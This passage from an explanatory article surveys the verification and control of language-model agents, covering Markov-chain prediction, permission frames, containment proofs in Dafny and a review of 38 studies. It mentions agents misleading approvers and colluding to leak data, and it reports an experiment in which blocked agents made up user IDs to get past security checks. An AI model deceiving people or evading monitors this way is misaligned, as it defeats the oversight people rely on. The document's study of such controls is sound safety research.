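Suppose one tool leads to a fix with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.2, and the agent picks the better tool only a quarter of the time. The maximum probability of a fix is 0.6, but the agent succeeds with probability 0.25 · 0.6 + 0.75 · 0.2 = 0.3. To predict what the agent will do, the program must also set the probabilities of the agent's choices to their observed frequencies, which turns the model into a Markov chain.

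*ProbGuard* (2025) learns such a chain. Dantas and colleagues report that it warned of violations in simulated driving up to 15.84 seconds in advance without false alarms. It reduced unsafe behavior in household tasks by 65 percent. These predictions are reliable only while the agent and its surroundings behave as they did in the recorded runs.

### An agent that may do anything

The opposite approach assumes nothing about the agent. A language model acts on the world through an ordinary program, called the frame here, which receives the language model's requests and either carries them out or refuses them. Unlike the language model, the frame follows a rule that a checker can read. In ATL terms, the frame is the coalition, its code is the given strategy, and the language model is one of the other agents.

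Suppose an agent can read files, ask a person for approval or request a deletion. The frame deletes a file only if it has an approval, and each approval covers one deletion.

| State of the frame | Agent reads a file | Agent asks for approval | Agent requests a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | No change | Approval if the person agrees, otherwise no change | Frame refuses, no change |
| Approval | No change | No change | Frame deletes the file and returns to "no approval" |

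On every path, each deletion has its own approval. This holds for any sequence of requests, so a checker can prove it without knowing anything about the language model. But the agent may not meet the goal of eventually deleting the file, because it may keep reading forever. A frame that only permits or refuses actions can guarantee that certain things never happen, but not that the agent finishes its task. The proof also does not cover how the agent got the approval, and the agent may have misled the person who gave it.

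*AgentVerify* (2026) applies this idea with 23 LTL templates, including one that requires human approval for high-risk actions. On 15 artificial scenarios, its reported accuracy was 86.67 percent, compared with 80 percent for a simpler method, a difference of one scenario. These figures are for the part of the tool that checks recorded runs, and checking a recorded run proves something only about that run.

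Some frames rely on components that make mistakes, such as detectors for personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper limit on the probability of a violation that holds however the mistakes are correlated. Suppose data can leak only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1 percent of cases. Both fail in 0.01 percent of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 1 percent if they always miss the same cases. The safe limit is therefore 1 percent.

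### What a survey of 38 studies found

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. None showed model checking on realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions; the verified systems handled 5 to 30. One tool checked workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it needs the whole graph in advance, and most agents decide what to do as they go.

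Only two of the studies verified systems with several agents, and neither used ATL. Dantas and colleagues see this as a gap, because checking each agent separately can miss what the agents do together. But checking their joint behavior does not always require ATL. If a checker examines the whole system and allows every language model to take any action, a proof that no path leads to a data leak covers every way the models could collude. If some path does lead to a leak, ATL becomes useful because it can show which agents could force one together.

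Dantas and colleagues consider translation into formal language the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's formal descriptions of planning problems were syntactically valid, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. A checker that receives the wrong formula may approve an unsafe plan. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this figure is weak evidence about current models.

The evidence in the survey is thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten relevant studies they had missed, including AgentGuard. Their finding about long tasks is therefore not conclusive, because they may also have missed a study that model-checked such a task.

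### Proofs that hold for tasks of any length

Long tasks are not a problem if the proof is about the frame. The frame in the deletion example has two states, and the proof covers a run of ten million actions as well as a run of ten. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, turn this into a general method. The frame accepts only a fixed set of action types, and the verifier assumes that the agent may choose any of them at every step. The proof has two parts:

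1. In a simplified model of the frame, every sequence of actions respects the safety policy.
2. The detailed model of the frame starts in a state that matches the simplified one. Each of its steps matches a simplified step with the same action, and if the simplified step respects the policy, so does the detailed one.

For any run of the detailed model, part 2 provides a simplified run that matches it step by step. By part 1, the simplified run respects the policy, so the detailed run does too. The argument does not depend on how the agent chose its actions, so it also holds for a more capable agent.

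Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove such a policy for PocketFlow, a small framework for language-model agents. Under the policy, the agent can read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps.

The guarantee also needs two assumptions that Dafny cannot check. The first is that every effect of the agent on the outside world passes through the frame, but a bug in the operating system could let the agent bypass it. The second is that the policy captures what the designers intended. If the permitted actions include "run any command", the proof rules out very little. The method also does not cover whether the agent tells the truth.

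One experiment shows how a policy can restrict nothing. Language models wrote the specifications from a template that did not fit one of the programs. A model that could see that program's code left a field of the template unused, so the rule about that field was true in every state. The specification still passed all three of the researchers' quality tests.

Even a frame with the right policy may stop an agent from being useful. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment by Sah and colleagues in which a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of the unsafe actions of two small language models. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, they often made up user IDs to get past the security checks.

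A frame can also steer the agent toward a permitted action instead of only refusing. Dantas and colleagues report that the Agent-C system does this while the language model is generating its next action. With GPT-5, it raised rule compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and the task completion score from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.
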